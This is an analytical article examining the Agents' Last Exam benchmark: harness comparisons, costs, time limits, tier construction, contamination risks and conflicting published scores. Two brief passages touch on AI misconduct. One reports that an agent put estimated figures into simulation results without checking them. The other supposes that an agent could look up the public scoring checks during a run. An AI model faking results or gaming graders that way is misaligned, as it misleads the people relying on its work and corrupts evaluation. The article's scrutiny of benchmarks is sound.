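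GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, which also has about 100 command-line tasks, but only 23.3% on ALE-CLI. The specialist knowledge that ALE requires and the greater length of its tasks are more likely causes than trouble with windows and menus, which can't explain a gap between two sets of command-line tasks.

Sun nevertheless expects graphical software to remain important for agents. Game companies are unlikely to open their internal systems to outside programs, and much business software offers few or no commands that a script can call. An agent that can only write scripts couldn't use such software. ALE's scores don't measure how often office work requires software like this, because the builders had to choose programs they could install and run on a test machine.

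### ALE-Claw, the builders' own harness

The team built ALE-Claw to find out whether a basic harness could match the elaborate commercial ones. It is a simplified version of OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people can leave running for months. The team removed features that a single test doesn't need, such as scheduled jobs, messaging channels and plug-ins, which shortened the model's standing instructions by about 65%. They kept OpenClaw's methods for condensing long records and added a combined desktop tool and a visual sub-agent.

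Sun and colleagues report that ALE-Claw performs about as well as OpenClaw with the same model. Their results support this for two of the three models they tried in both. ALE-Claw passed slightly more tasks than OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 (23.0% compared with 21.1%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (18.4% compared with 15.1%). But with GPT-5.4, it passed 11.8%, compared with 20.5% for OpenClaw.

The team rewrote the harness in Python, which makes it easy to remove one component and measure how much it matters. Sun and colleagues have not published such a test. In the talk, Sun said that a well-designed lightweight harness can cut costs by 41% with no meaningful loss of performance.

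ALE-Claw has since been commonly used to run Google's models, including Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader in the earlier Snorkel AI snapshot of V1.1. According to LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam* page, which tracks published scores, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 4 Argon with ALE-Claw in October, then used its own harness, Antigravity-CLI, for a V1.1 result in November. Differences between old and new Gemini scores may therefore partly reflect a change of harness.

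### Does the model matter more than the harness?

Sun and colleagues ran 12 models in the same harness, OpenClaw, to measure how much the model affects the pass rate. The rate ranged from 4.3% for Grok 4.3 to 21.1% for GPT-5.5, a difference of 16.8 percentage points. They then kept the model the same and changed the harness. The difference between the best and worst harness was 4.9 points for GPT-5.5, across five harnesses, and 7.2 points for Opus 4.7, across three. They conclude that the choice of model matters roughly three times as much as the choice of harness.

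With the slightly different OpenClaw pass rates quoted earlier, 22.8% for GPT-5.5 and 4.4% for Grok 4.3, the gap between models would be 18.4 points. That fits the "up to 18 points" Sun mentioned in the talk and doesn't change the conclusion.

But the comparison makes the choice of model look more important than it may be in practice. A range tends to grow as more items are added, and the 12 models included several much weaker ones, while the harnesses were all competitive products. The five best models in OpenClaw scored between 14.1% and 21.1%, a range of 7.0 points, which is close to the ranges for harnesses. Someone choosing among leading models may gain about as much from picking the right harness as from picking the right model.

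The pass rates also suggest that some combinations work much better than others:

| Model | Codex | ALE-Claw | OpenClaw | Cursor | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | 23.0% | 21.1% | 20.7% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.2% | 11.8% | 20.5% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 18.4% | 15.1% | 20.4% | 13.2% |

GPT-5.4's pass rate was 13.3 percentage points higher in OpenClaw than in Codex, although Codex was the best harness for GPT-5.5. Sun and colleagues left GPT-5.4 out of their analysis of harnesses. Had they included it, the largest harness effect would have been nearly as big as the effect of changing the model. A fault or an unsuitable setting may partly explain the 13.3-point gap. GPT-5.4's runs took more than three times as long in total in OpenClaw as in Codex, so perhaps many of the Codex runs ended too early.

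The ALE results are mixed on whether models do best in their own maker's harness. GPT-5.5 did best in OpenAI's Codex, but Opus 4.7 did worst in Anthropic's Claude Code. *AgencyBench* (Liu, 2026), a benchmark of 138 tasks based on everyday uses of AI, found that proprietary models did best in their makers' own software, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in Anthropic's.

On ALE-CLI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed nearly twice as many tasks in the best harness as in the worst. Its pass rate was 16.7% in Claude Code, 13.3% in ForgeCode, 13.2% in Hermes, 11.9% in Terminus and 9.0% in OpenHands.

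Small differences between harnesses deserve less attention, because each task is worth about 0.7 points and the team repeated only some of the runs. For GPT-5.5, the 4.9-point difference between harnesses amounts to seven or eight tasks. In the V1.1 snapshot, MiniMax M3.1 Flash passed the same number of tasks in Codex and in Claude Code.

### Is five hours enough?

The five-hour limit stopped 3.8% of runs overall, but the rate varied from 0.3% in OpenHands to 5.7% in OpenClaw. It was also about twice as high in Last-Exam, the hardest group of tasks, as in the other two:

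| Difficulty group | Mean score of runs that ended earlier | Mean score of runs stopped at five hours | Share of runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 48.6 | 39.2 | 3.1% |
| Full-Spectrum | 25.9 | 17.7 | 3.2% |
| Last-Exam | 7.0 | 1.3 | 6.4% |

The stopped runs scored lower in every group, but the time limit may not be the cause, because an agent that is struggling with a task is likely to take longer and do worse. Even if every stopped run would have passed with more time, the pass rate over all runs would have risen by only 3.8 points, so the limit can't explain why agents failed most of the exam.

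Most agents stop long before five hours. In the V1.1 snapshot, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged about 87 minutes per task and Kimi 3.1 Pro about 30, and each passed 53 tasks. Published run times need some caution because they differ between sources. Sun and colleagues give times totaling about 390 hours for GPT-5.5 in Codex, while Snorkel AI listed less than 81 hours for the same combination at launch. Repeated runs or retries may account for the difference.

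Experts supposedly needed days or weeks for these projects, but an agent reads and writes much faster than a person, so five hours is probably generous for a tax return or a legal audit.

The time limit may be too short for tasks that consist mostly of computation. One of the hardest tasks involves calculating how silicon absorbs light, which takes as long to run for an agent as for a person. If a correct simulation took four hours, the agent wouldn't have time to rerun it after a mistake. Sun and colleagues don't report how long the experts' own procedures take on the test machines, so it is unclear how many tasks have this problem.

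In *EdgeBench*, ByteDance Seed (2026), the AI research group of the company behind TikTok, had agents work on each task for at least 12 hours. It puts the average ALE run at roughly one hour. The 134 tasks in *EdgeBench* cover areas such as science, software engineering, office work and formal mathematics. The recorded estimates of the effort a human expert would need average 57.2 hours and go up to 320.

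EdgeBench agents also receive feedback while they work. They can run their own tests at any time and can submit a draft to a separate judge, which checks it against hidden criteria and returns a score or comments. In ALE, an agent can test its own work but gets no feedback from the scoring program before it stops.

With this feedback, agents kept improving for hours. ByteDance Seed ran five models three times on each task and found that the average score closely followed this curve:

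S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time spent working, S_max is the score the agent would eventually approach, t_mid is the time it needs to reach half of S_max, and β sets how steeply the score rises. If t_mid were two hours and β were 1, the agent would reach 71% of S_max after five hours and 86% after 12, so its score at a five-hour limit would be well below what it could reach with more time. The same kind of curve fitted longer runs of 28 and 72 hours, which covered fewer tasks and models.

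These results don't carry over directly to ALE. ByteDance Seed chose tasks that leave room for steady improvement, such as optimisation problems with no known best answer, and excluded those that depend mainly on operating graphical software. Its curve also tracks the best score so far, which cannot fall. ALE scores only the files an agent leaves at the end, so an agent given an extra seven hours could lower its score by damaging work that was already correct.

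More time also wouldn't help an agent that stops early. Opus 4.7 put estimates into the moulding results instead of waiting for the simulation and checking the numbers. A longer limit alone wouldn't have changed that, but a reviewer who sent the file back might have. Professionals often get such feedback from a client or colleague during a project that lasts days, while an ALE agent has to get everything right before anyone looks at its work.

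## How the three difficulty tiers were defined

Sun and colleagues divided the public tasks into three difficulty tiers because runs that last hours cost money. A developer can run one tier alone.

They put the average cost of running a frontier agent on one task at $3 to $10. At that price, the 152 tasks in the main results would cost between about $460 and $1,520. The actual bills varied much more:

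| Agent | Near-Term (67 tasks) | Full-Spectrum (55) | Last-Exam (38) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 in Cursor | $23 | $30 | $34 | $87 |
| GPT-5.5 in ALE-Claw | $148 | $71 | $107 | $326 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in ALE-Claw | $312 | $258 | $594 | $1,164 |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | $953 | $609 | $840 | $2,402 |

That is about $0.54 per task for the cheapest of these agents and $15 for the most expensive. In the Snorkel AI talk, Sun mentioned a Claude evaluation that cost $4,000 for 100 tasks, or $40 each. Spending more didn't reliably lead to better results. Fable 5 cost nearly 28 times as much as Composer 2.5 but passed 22.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.4% for Composer 2.5.

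The hardest tasks were also poor value for money at the time. Running Opus 4.7 in ALE-Claw cost $312 on the Near-Term tasks, where it passed 19, and another $594 on the Last-Exam tasks, where it passed none. A team testing whether a change to its harness helped would learn very little from the Last-Exam tasks.

### What each tier contains

| Tier | Tasks | How the builders describe it | Suggested use |
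|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | Work that current frontier agents can partly complete | Quick tests and leaderboard competition |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | At least one task from each of the 55 subdomains | Broad evaluation |
| Last-Exam | 38 | The hardest workflows, on which most agents have a pass rate of 0% | Occasional milestone tests |

Sun and colleagues don't give a cut-off for either tier that depends on agents' results. They also don't say which agents they used to sort the tasks, or how many attempts each agent had.

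Agents with a pass rate of 0% could still earn partial credit. For example, Opus 4.7 scored 47.6% on the injection-moulding task in Last-Exam.

The three tiers' sizes add up to 160 tasks, but the main results cover only 152 different tasks, so some tasks belong to more than one tier. Near-Term and Last-Exam should not share any, since their descriptions conflict. If they share none, eight Full-Spectrum tasks also belong to one of the other two tiers.

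GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw passed 24 tasks in Near-Term, ten in Full-Spectrum and none in Last-Exam, for a total of 34. But its overall pass rate of 21.1% corresponds to only 32 of the 152 tasks, so at least two of the tasks it passed must be in both Near-Term and Full-Spectrum.

### Why the tiers are not three steps on one scale

The Near-Term and Last-Exam tiers depend on how well agents did on a task. The Full-Spectrum tier depends on which field the task comes from, so it can include both easy and hard tasks.

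Agents generally scored lower on Full-Spectrum than on Near-Term, and lower still on Last-Exam. Full-Spectrum's middle position doesn't mean that each of its tasks is moderately difficult, because a group of mixed difficulty will usually have an average between those of an easy group and a hard one.

Near-Term also leaves out some tasks that agents could do. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed an average of 12.5 Full-Spectrum tasks. Even if these included all eight shared tasks, at least four were outside Near-Term. If the overlap is as described above, 47 of the 152 tasks are only in Full-Spectrum, and their tier does not indicate how hard they are.

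Full-Spectrum has 55 tasks for 55 subdomains, so it must have exactly one for each, assuming that no task belongs to two. Its pass rate therefore has the advantage of giving every field equal weight, unlike the overall rate. One task is very little evidence about a field, but all 55 together give a reasonable idea of whether an agent succeeds at only a few kinds of work.

Near-Term is less suitable for that purpose because it consists of work that agents can partly do, so it will tend to favour the fields where they are already strong. Developers who follow the advice to use it for rapid iteration may therefore improve their agents most in those fields.

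### Whether expert time or complexity played a part

Last-Exam tasks were hard for agents in 2026, but they are not necessarily longer or more difficult for a person than tasks in the other tiers. The tier definitions don't include length or human difficulty. Even the Near-Term tasks had to meet the exam's complexity requirement, and there are no measured expert times to compare between tiers.

Comparing similar tasks suggests that the amount of work sometimes affected a task's tier. Extracting Apple's balance sheet from its annual report is a Near-Term task, while turning a company's annual report into a full set of structured accounts is a Last-Exam task. Snorkel AI describes the latter as involving several steps of extraction and cross-checking.

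Another pair of tasks differs mainly in scale. In both, the agent has to download Chinese companies' annual reports, extract the records of their core technical staff and put everything in one workbook. The version with 300 reports is in Full-Spectrum and the one with 1,500 is in Last-Exam. The larger task gives an agent many more chances to make a mistake, though it doesn't require more expertise. An agent that handled each report correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all 300 right about 74% of the time and all 1,500 right only 22% of the time.

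Complexity is a less convincing explanation for the tiers of two tasks in Flowable, a program for automating business processes. In one, the agent redesigns a juice company's production schedule to cope with a shortage of raw materials and a quality problem. The other is the approval process with the vacant manager's post. Both are labeled L3, presumably for the third level of difficulty, but the scheduling task is in the Near-Term tier and the approval task is in Last-Exam, possibly because agents' results on them differed.

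Windows tasks make up a larger share of Last-Exam (18 of 38 tasks, or 47%) than of Near-Term (30%) or Full-Spectrum (24%). They often involve professional desktop software, which may be part of what makes Last-Exam difficult. But that can't fully explain the difficulty, because Codex with GPT-5.5 passed none of the tier's 20 Linux tasks either.

According to Snorkel AI's launch announcement, reviewers assess a task's difficulty and quality before it joins the benchmark, and the team then runs frontier agents on it "to calibrate difficulty before release." So the reviewers' judgement may have had some influence on the tiers. But "calibrate" could mean assigning a finished task to a tier or changing the task until it was hard enough. Neither Snorkel AI nor Sun and colleagues explain how the reviewers' assessments and the agents' results were combined.

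### The problem with choosing tasks that agents fail

If the builders put tasks in Last-Exam because agents failed them, those agents' low pass rate on Last-Exam is to be expected. A class would also score low on an exam made up only of questions it had already got wrong. Selection has the opposite effect on Near-Term pass rates, because tasks were included in that tier only if agents had some success on them.

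When the exam launched, Snorkel AI cited forecasts that agents would outperform people at almost all jobs by 2026 or 2027 and called the exam's results "a reality check". One of the two figures it gave was the pass rate on the hardest tier. That rate shows that tasks this hard for agents exist, but not how common they are in professional work, which the forecasts depend on.

The overall pass rate also depends on how many hard tasks the builders chose to include. Last-Exam makes up 38 of the 152 tasks, a quarter of the total. Sun and colleagues write that the public set contains the whole tier, while the private pool has proportionally more Near-Term tasks. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of the 152 tasks, but none of those in Last-Exam, so it passed 32% of the other 114.

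The choice of agents used to sort the tasks could also make comparisons between agents unfair. If the builders had used only Claude models, for example, the hardest tier would contain tasks that Claude models are particularly bad at, and a GPT model of equal ability would probably do better on it. Using agents from several companies would reduce this bias.

Bad luck is a smaller concern. An agent with a 20% chance of passing a task will fail three times in a row about half the time, so a tier based on a few attempts by one agent would include some tasks that agent could pass on another attempt. But if 16 agents each had an independent 20% chance, all of them would fail only about 3% of the time.

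### What Last-Exam is good for

The objection is strongest against the agents that helped define the tier, because the selection explains why the pass rate started near zero. A model released later had no part in the selection, so its passes are informative. Claude Opus 5.5 has since passed six of the 38 tasks, a rise that the selection doesn't explain. No agent in the main results had passed more than one.

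The rise could have other explanations, since all the tasks were public and developers could have trained on similar ones. Still, a fixed set of tasks that agents once failed is a sensible way to track progress. Agents can still improve on it after mastering the easier tasks, and the task descriptions show what kind of work has become possible.

Pass rates on the hardest tier, Last-Exam, can show agents' progress over time only if its set of tasks stays fixed. If each new release of the exam filled the tier with whatever the latest agents failed, the pass rate would start near zero every time, however much the agents had improved. Snorkel AI's page for V1.1 gives only overall results, so it can't be used to extend the record of Last-Exam pass rates.

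Mean scores also help to separate agents that passed almost no tasks. In the main results, mean scores on the Last-Exam tier ranged from 0.0% for GPT-5.4 in Codex to 12.8% for GPT-5.5 in ALE-Claw, which suggests that some agents got much further into the work than others.

### Results by tier at the launch

These are some of the leading agents in the fourth version of the paper. Newer models have since passed all of them overall.

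| Agent | Near-Term pass rate | Full-Spectrum pass rate | Last-Exam pass rate | Last-Exam mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in ALE-Claw | 32.8% | 23.6% | 2.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| Composer 2.5 in Cursor | 34.3% | 18.2% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Cursor | 29.9% | 20.0% | 2.6% | 11.4% |

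Codex with GPT-5.5 had the best overall pass rate, but only because of the Near-Term tier, where it passed an average of 25.5 tasks and ALE-Claw passed 22. ALE-Claw was slightly ahead in the other two tiers, leading by half a task in Full-Spectrum.

Sun and colleagues write that Codex with GPT-5.5 "scores below 50%" on the easiest tier, Near-Term, and under 10% on the hardest. This is true of its pass rates, but its mean scores, which include partial credit, were 64.7% and 11.2%.

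### Why the average on the hardest tier fell from 2.6% to below 1%

In the June version of their abstract, Sun and colleagues reported an average full pass rate of 2.6% on the hardest tier. By 30 June, three weeks later, Snorkel AI was describing the rate as below 1%, and the October version of the paper does too. The lower figure does not mean that agents got worse in those three weeks.

With 38 Last-Exam tasks, an agent that attempts each task once can score only in steps of about 2.6 percentage points. In the October results, four of the 16 mainstream combinations of model and harness passed one task each, and the others apparently passed none, which gives an average of about 0.7%.

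An average of 2.6% would have required 16 passes in total across the 16 combinations. This seems unlikely even in June, because nine of the ten agents on the launch leaderboard had the same overall pass rates as in October. The most likely explanation is that somebody reported the best individual result, one task passed, as the average. The June figure could also have been an average over a smaller group of stronger agents. Sun and colleagues don't explain the change.

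The lower figure is the better average to quote. The correction is smaller than it sounds, because it concerns about a dozen passes across more than 600 attempts.

### Why the best overall result has three values

Published pass rates for GPT-5.5 in Codex also differ, although all of them describe the best agent at the launch:

| Pass rate | Where it appears | Passes that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
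| 26.2% | An earlier set of the paper's results | 39 of 149 |
| 25.0% | The launch leaderboard | 38 of 152 |
| 24.0% | The fourth version of the paper | 36.5 of 152 |

The 26.2% figure is probably the oldest. Snorkel AI rounded it to 26% in the text of its launch announcement, even though the leaderboard on the same page had 25.0%.

The older figure may be higher because it counted some tasks twice. The earlier results also gave GPT-5.5 pass rates of 22.8% in OpenClaw and 20.1% in Droid, which fit 34 and 30 passes out of 149. Adding up the passes in each tier gives the same totals, with tasks that belong to two tiers counted twice. The later rates, 21.1% and 19.1%, fit 32 and 29 passes out of 152, which match the totals when each shared task counts once. Removing one duplicate from Codex's 39 passes would likewise leave the 38 on the leaderboard.

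The drop from 25.0% to 24.0% seems to come from including repeated runs that went slightly worse. Sun and colleagues repeated some of the Codex runs, and the figure of 36.5 passes must be an average that includes repeats, because no single run can pass half a task.

The average over repeated runs is the most reliable of the three because it depends less on luck. But the highest and lowest values are only about two and a half tasks apart, so the choice between them hardly affects what can be concluded about agents from the launch results. It matters more for the ranking, because Codex's lead over GPT-5.5 in ALE-Claw, which passed 35 tasks, was three tasks on the launch leaderboard and one and a half in the October version.

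## The public sample, the private pool and the rotation of tasks

Every ALE score discussed so far comes from tasks that anyone can read online, which creates a risk of contamination, meaning that a model was exposed to the tasks or answers before the test. According to Sun and colleagues, the tasks can end up in a model's training data, often by accident, or a developer can tune an agent to the test. Both can raise the score without an equal improvement in ability. For example, an agent that has learned what Apple's 2024 balance sheet should look like may still be unable to extract another company's.

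Developers have good reason to want high scores. OpenAI featured ALE as its main external benchmark when it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, a month after the exam came out, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026). In the Snorkel AI talk, Sun answered "Yes, and people will" when asked whether people could raise a model's score by training it further on the tasks.

### How the builders protect the tasks

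The builders have released about 10% of the 1,490 task instances and keep the rest secret. They approve each request for the released tasks' reference outputs by hand. The terms for these outputs, called *Reference (Ground-Truth) Data*, forbid training models on them, showing them to an agent during a test or passing them on. The builders log who uses the data and when, and can withdraw access or exclude users from the leaderboard for misuse.

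This should keep the answers out of text scraped from the web. It protects much less against a developer who wants to cheat, because anyone who tests a model independently needs the answers to score it. Google DeepMind calculated its own result for V1.1, so it presumably has them. The builders would find it hard to tell whether a company in that position had also used the answers in training.

The restrictions cover only the answers. ThakiCloud's *Agents Last Exam* (2026), a company blog post, says the open dataset's licence allows modification and commercial use as long as users credit the source. A developer could therefore hire accountants to complete the public tax return and train a model on their work. The scoring programs are also public, and agents can search the web during a run, so an agent could in principle look up the checks its output must pass.

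Private tasks are safer, but testing a commercial model on one usually means sending the task to the company that runs the model. The builders also share records of runs with AI labs, and Sun didn't say in the talk whether those records include private tasks.

### The plan to rotate the tasks

The builders can't protect public tasks by keeping them secret, so they plan to retire some about every six months and release private ones in their place. Sun argued that an agent tuned to one batch would then do worse on the next.

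How well rotation works depends on how much the new tasks differ from the old ones. If the builders replace one gcode workpiece with another, an agent that has memorised the first tool path gains nothing, but an agent tuned to the workflow keeps its advantage. That advantage may be deserved, since planning cuts for any part is a useful skill, but it would still make the agent look better at manufacturing as a whole than it is. In July, Berkeley RDI asked experts for "scalable task families" and "repeatable task pipelines", which suggests that many future tasks will be variants of the same procedure.

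A lower score on a new batch could also mean that the batch is harder. The builders could check this by testing a model that predates both batches on each.

No full rotation seems to have happened by early December 2026, although the first is due about now. V1.1, in use by mid-November, is a new public set, but Snorkel AI doesn't call it a rotation, and it reuses old tasks. Five of the eight sample tasks that Snorkel AI shows for V1.1 are also among its samples for the first version. A sixth, laying out a circuit board in KiCad, was in the paper's Last-Exam tier.

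The 1,017 private instances could replace a 150-task public set nearly seven times. But many private tasks require licensed software or private data, according to Snorkel AI, so the builders may never be able to release them. New tasks would help, and Berkeley RDI expected the collection to reach 5,000 by the end of 2026. That now looks unlikely, since the collection still had 1,490 in late October, according to the paper.

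Last-Exam will be the hardest tier to rotate because all of its tasks are already public. The builders will have to create new ones or look for private tasks that current agents fail. There are also no hidden Last-Exam tasks for checking whether Claude Opus 5.5's six passes on this tier reflect general ability or familiarity with the tasks.

### Whether official scores use private tasks

Snorkel AI writes that "held-out private tasks score the official leaderboard". This would be a much stronger defence than restricting the answers, because developers couldn't practise on the tasks used for the leaderboard.

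The builders don't yet seem to have carried out their plan to score agents on private tasks, at least in public. Snorkel AI describes V1.1 as an evaluation on 122 public tasks, and every pass rate on its leaderboard of 23 November matches a whole number of passes out of 122. Berkeley RDI likewise reported GPT-5.6 Sol's 30.6% as a result on the first version's 152 tasks.

Without changing the main leaderboard, they could publish a score on the private pool next to each public score. If the gap between the two widened with newer models, that would be a warning sign of contamination.

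### How well the public set represents the whole

Sun and colleagues used the full pool once, to check whether the public tasks were representative. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 on it and compared the agent's pass rate in each domain with its rate on the public tasks. The correlation was r = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. The agent mostly did well overall in the same domains where it did well on the public tasks.

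Pass rates on the public tasks can correlate highly with pass rates on all tasks without being equal to them. Suppose an agent passed 10%, 20% and 30% of the public tasks in three domains, and 30%, 40% and 50% of all tasks in the same domains. The correlation would be a perfect 1, but the public results would be 20 points too low in every domain.

The actual results were also lower on the public set, because it has a larger share of Last-Exam tasks and a smaller share of Near-Term ones than the full pool. Opus 4.7 in Claude Code passed 20 of the 152 public tasks (13.2%). It passed none of the 38 Last-Exam tasks, so its pass rate on the other 114 was 17.5%. Sun and colleagues don't give its overall pass rate on the full pool, but we can estimate it roughly. Last-Exam makes up a quarter of the public set but only about 3% of the 1,167 admitted instances. If the private tasks were as hard as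 those 114, the agent would pass about 17% of the full pool, and the pool's larger share of Near-Term tasks would raise the figure further.

The public sample is deliberately hard, so an agent's pass rate on it probably underestimates the share of all ALE tasks that the agent can do.

The correlation is imprecise. If the chart has one point for each of the 13 domains, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.97. The public rates depend on only 20 passes, and a domain with two public tasks can only have a rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. The public tasks are also part of the full pool, which makes the two sets of rates slightly more alike.

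Testing one agent can't show whether agents would rank in the same order on the full pool, which is what leaderboard readers mostly want to know. An agent that is unusually good at the kinds of work common in the private pool would rank higher on the full pool than on the public sample. Testing more agents would have been expensive but feasible. Sun and colleagues estimate $3 to $10 per task, so one run through the 1,167 admitted instances costs about $3,500 to $11,700.

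The test also provides little evidence about contamination, because Opus 4.7 came out before the public tasks did. Later models have had a chance to learn from them.

### From 150 public tasks to 122

Five different sizes for the public set are in circulation:

| Tasks | Where the figure appears | What may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Sun and colleagues, on their release policy | Tiers of 59, 55 and 36 tasks in an earlier version of the paper |
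| 152 | The paper's later results and Berkeley RDI in July | Tiers of 67, 55 and 38, with eight shared tasks counted once |
| 153 | ThakiCloud, on the open dataset in June | Unknown |
| 147 | Snorkel AI, on the archived first version | Unknown |
| 122 | Snorkel AI, on V1.1 | Unknown |

None of these sources gives an official reason for the changes. The first three figures are close enough that a few late additions or different ways of counting could explain the differences.

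The figure of 147 is odder because the leaderboard published with it still seems to use 152 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 38.2% matches 58 passes out of 152, but no whole number of passes out of 147. Perhaps 147 is an older count that left out tasks belonging to two tiers.

V1.1 is a real change, with 30 fewer tasks than the 152 used for the earlier scores. Six combinations of model and harness have results on both versions, which gives some idea of what the change did:

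| Agent | Passes in first version, of 152 | Passes in V1.1, of 122 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 58 (38.2%) | 53 (43.4%) |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 52 (34.2%) | 52 (42.6%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 46.5 (30.6%) | 37 (30.3%) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash in Claude Code | 45 (29.6%) | 36 (29.5%) |
| Kimi K3 in Kimi Code | 43 (28.3%) | 43 (35.2%) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash in Codex | 41 (27.0%) | 36 (29.5%) |

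(GPT-5.6 Luna is also on both leaderboards, but its V1.1 run had the reasoning effort turned off.)

On average, the six pass rates were 3.8 points higher on V1.1. If the builders had removed 30 tasks at random, each agent would have lost about a fifth of its passes and kept roughly the same pass rate, as happened to GPT-5.6 Sol and to MiniMax M3.1 Flash in Claude Code. But GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 passed as many tasks on the smaller set as on the larger one. Perhaps they had failed most of the removed tasks, or the builders repaired some faulty ones. The agents' second runs may also have gone better. MiniMax M3.1 Flash ran at a higher effort setting on V1.1.

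### Whether V1.1 covers 55 fields

Snorkel AI says that the 122 tasks span all 55 subdomains. It also gives the number of tasks in each of 13 groups:

| Group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Business and finance | 19 |
| Computing and mathematics | 19 |
| Health and medicine | 19 |
| Engineering | 16 |
| Physical sciences | 14 |
| Life sciences | 12 |
| Visual media | 11 |
| Psychology and neuroscience | 3 |
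| Education and information | 2 |
| Law | 2 |
| Transport and safety | 2 |
| Other | 2 |
| Social sciences | 1 |

It is doubtful that the tasks cover all 55 fields, although there are enough of them to do so. If each task belongs to one subdomain, the single social sciences task leaves any other subdomains in that group without one. The list also omits agriculture and environment, one of the paper's 13 domains, but includes psychology and neuroscience. Snorkel AI mentioned 14 task categories for the first version, so the agriculture tasks may have dropped out, or Snorkel AI may have moved them to another group.

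Even the first version may not have covered every field. In July, Berkeley RDI wrote that ALE's tasks "span 40 of ALE's 55 industry subdomains". It didn't say which tasks it meant, but it probably meant the public ones, because the paper reports that the whole collection has tasks in all 55. If so, the Full-Spectrum tier fell short of its aim of including every field. The safest reading of "55" on the V1.1 leaderboard is that it counts the fields in the exam's classification, not those covered by the 122 tasks.

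Business, computing and health tasks together make up 47% of the weight in the V1.1 pass rate. Passing both legal tasks instead of failing both would raise an agent's pass rate by only 1.6 percentage points.

### The latest scores and the June results

On 23 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led V1.1 with a pass rate of 45.9%. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 followed with 43.4%, then GPT-6 Astra with 42.6%. By 25 November, Snorkel AI listed a new top three: GPT-6.2 Astra with 47.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 with 46.9% and Qwen 4 with 46.7%.

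GPT-6.2 Astra passed only two more tasks than Gemini 4 Carbon. If the 122 tasks were a random sample of professional work, each of these pass rates would have a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points. Comparisons between agents are somewhat more precise because all of them take the same tasks, but a lead of one or two tasks is still very weak evidence that one agent is better.

Some published V1.1 figures use a different measure. A Google DeepMind model card from November gives 75.8%, which LLM Reference identifies as an average score with partial credit. The comparable figure for Gemini 4 Carbon on Snorkel AI's leaderboard is 77.4%, not 45.9%. LLM Reference also shows a rise of 32.6 points between 23 October and 18 November, which implies an earlier figure of 43.2%. The two figures probably come from different measures or different versions of the exam, so the rise isn't good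 evidence of a month's progress.

The V1.1 scores are not directly comparable with June's because the set of tasks has changed, along with its mix of fields and probably its difficulty. The top pass rate is now more than 20 points above June's best result of about 26%. Snorkel AI doesn't say how many Last-Exam tasks remain.

The archived leaderboard allows a fairer comparison because it uses only the first version. GPT-5.5 in Codex, the best agent at the launch, scored 26.6%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code scored 38.2%, a gain of about 12 points in less than six months. Some of that gain could come from practice on the public tasks, but there is no way to tell how much without scores on private ones.
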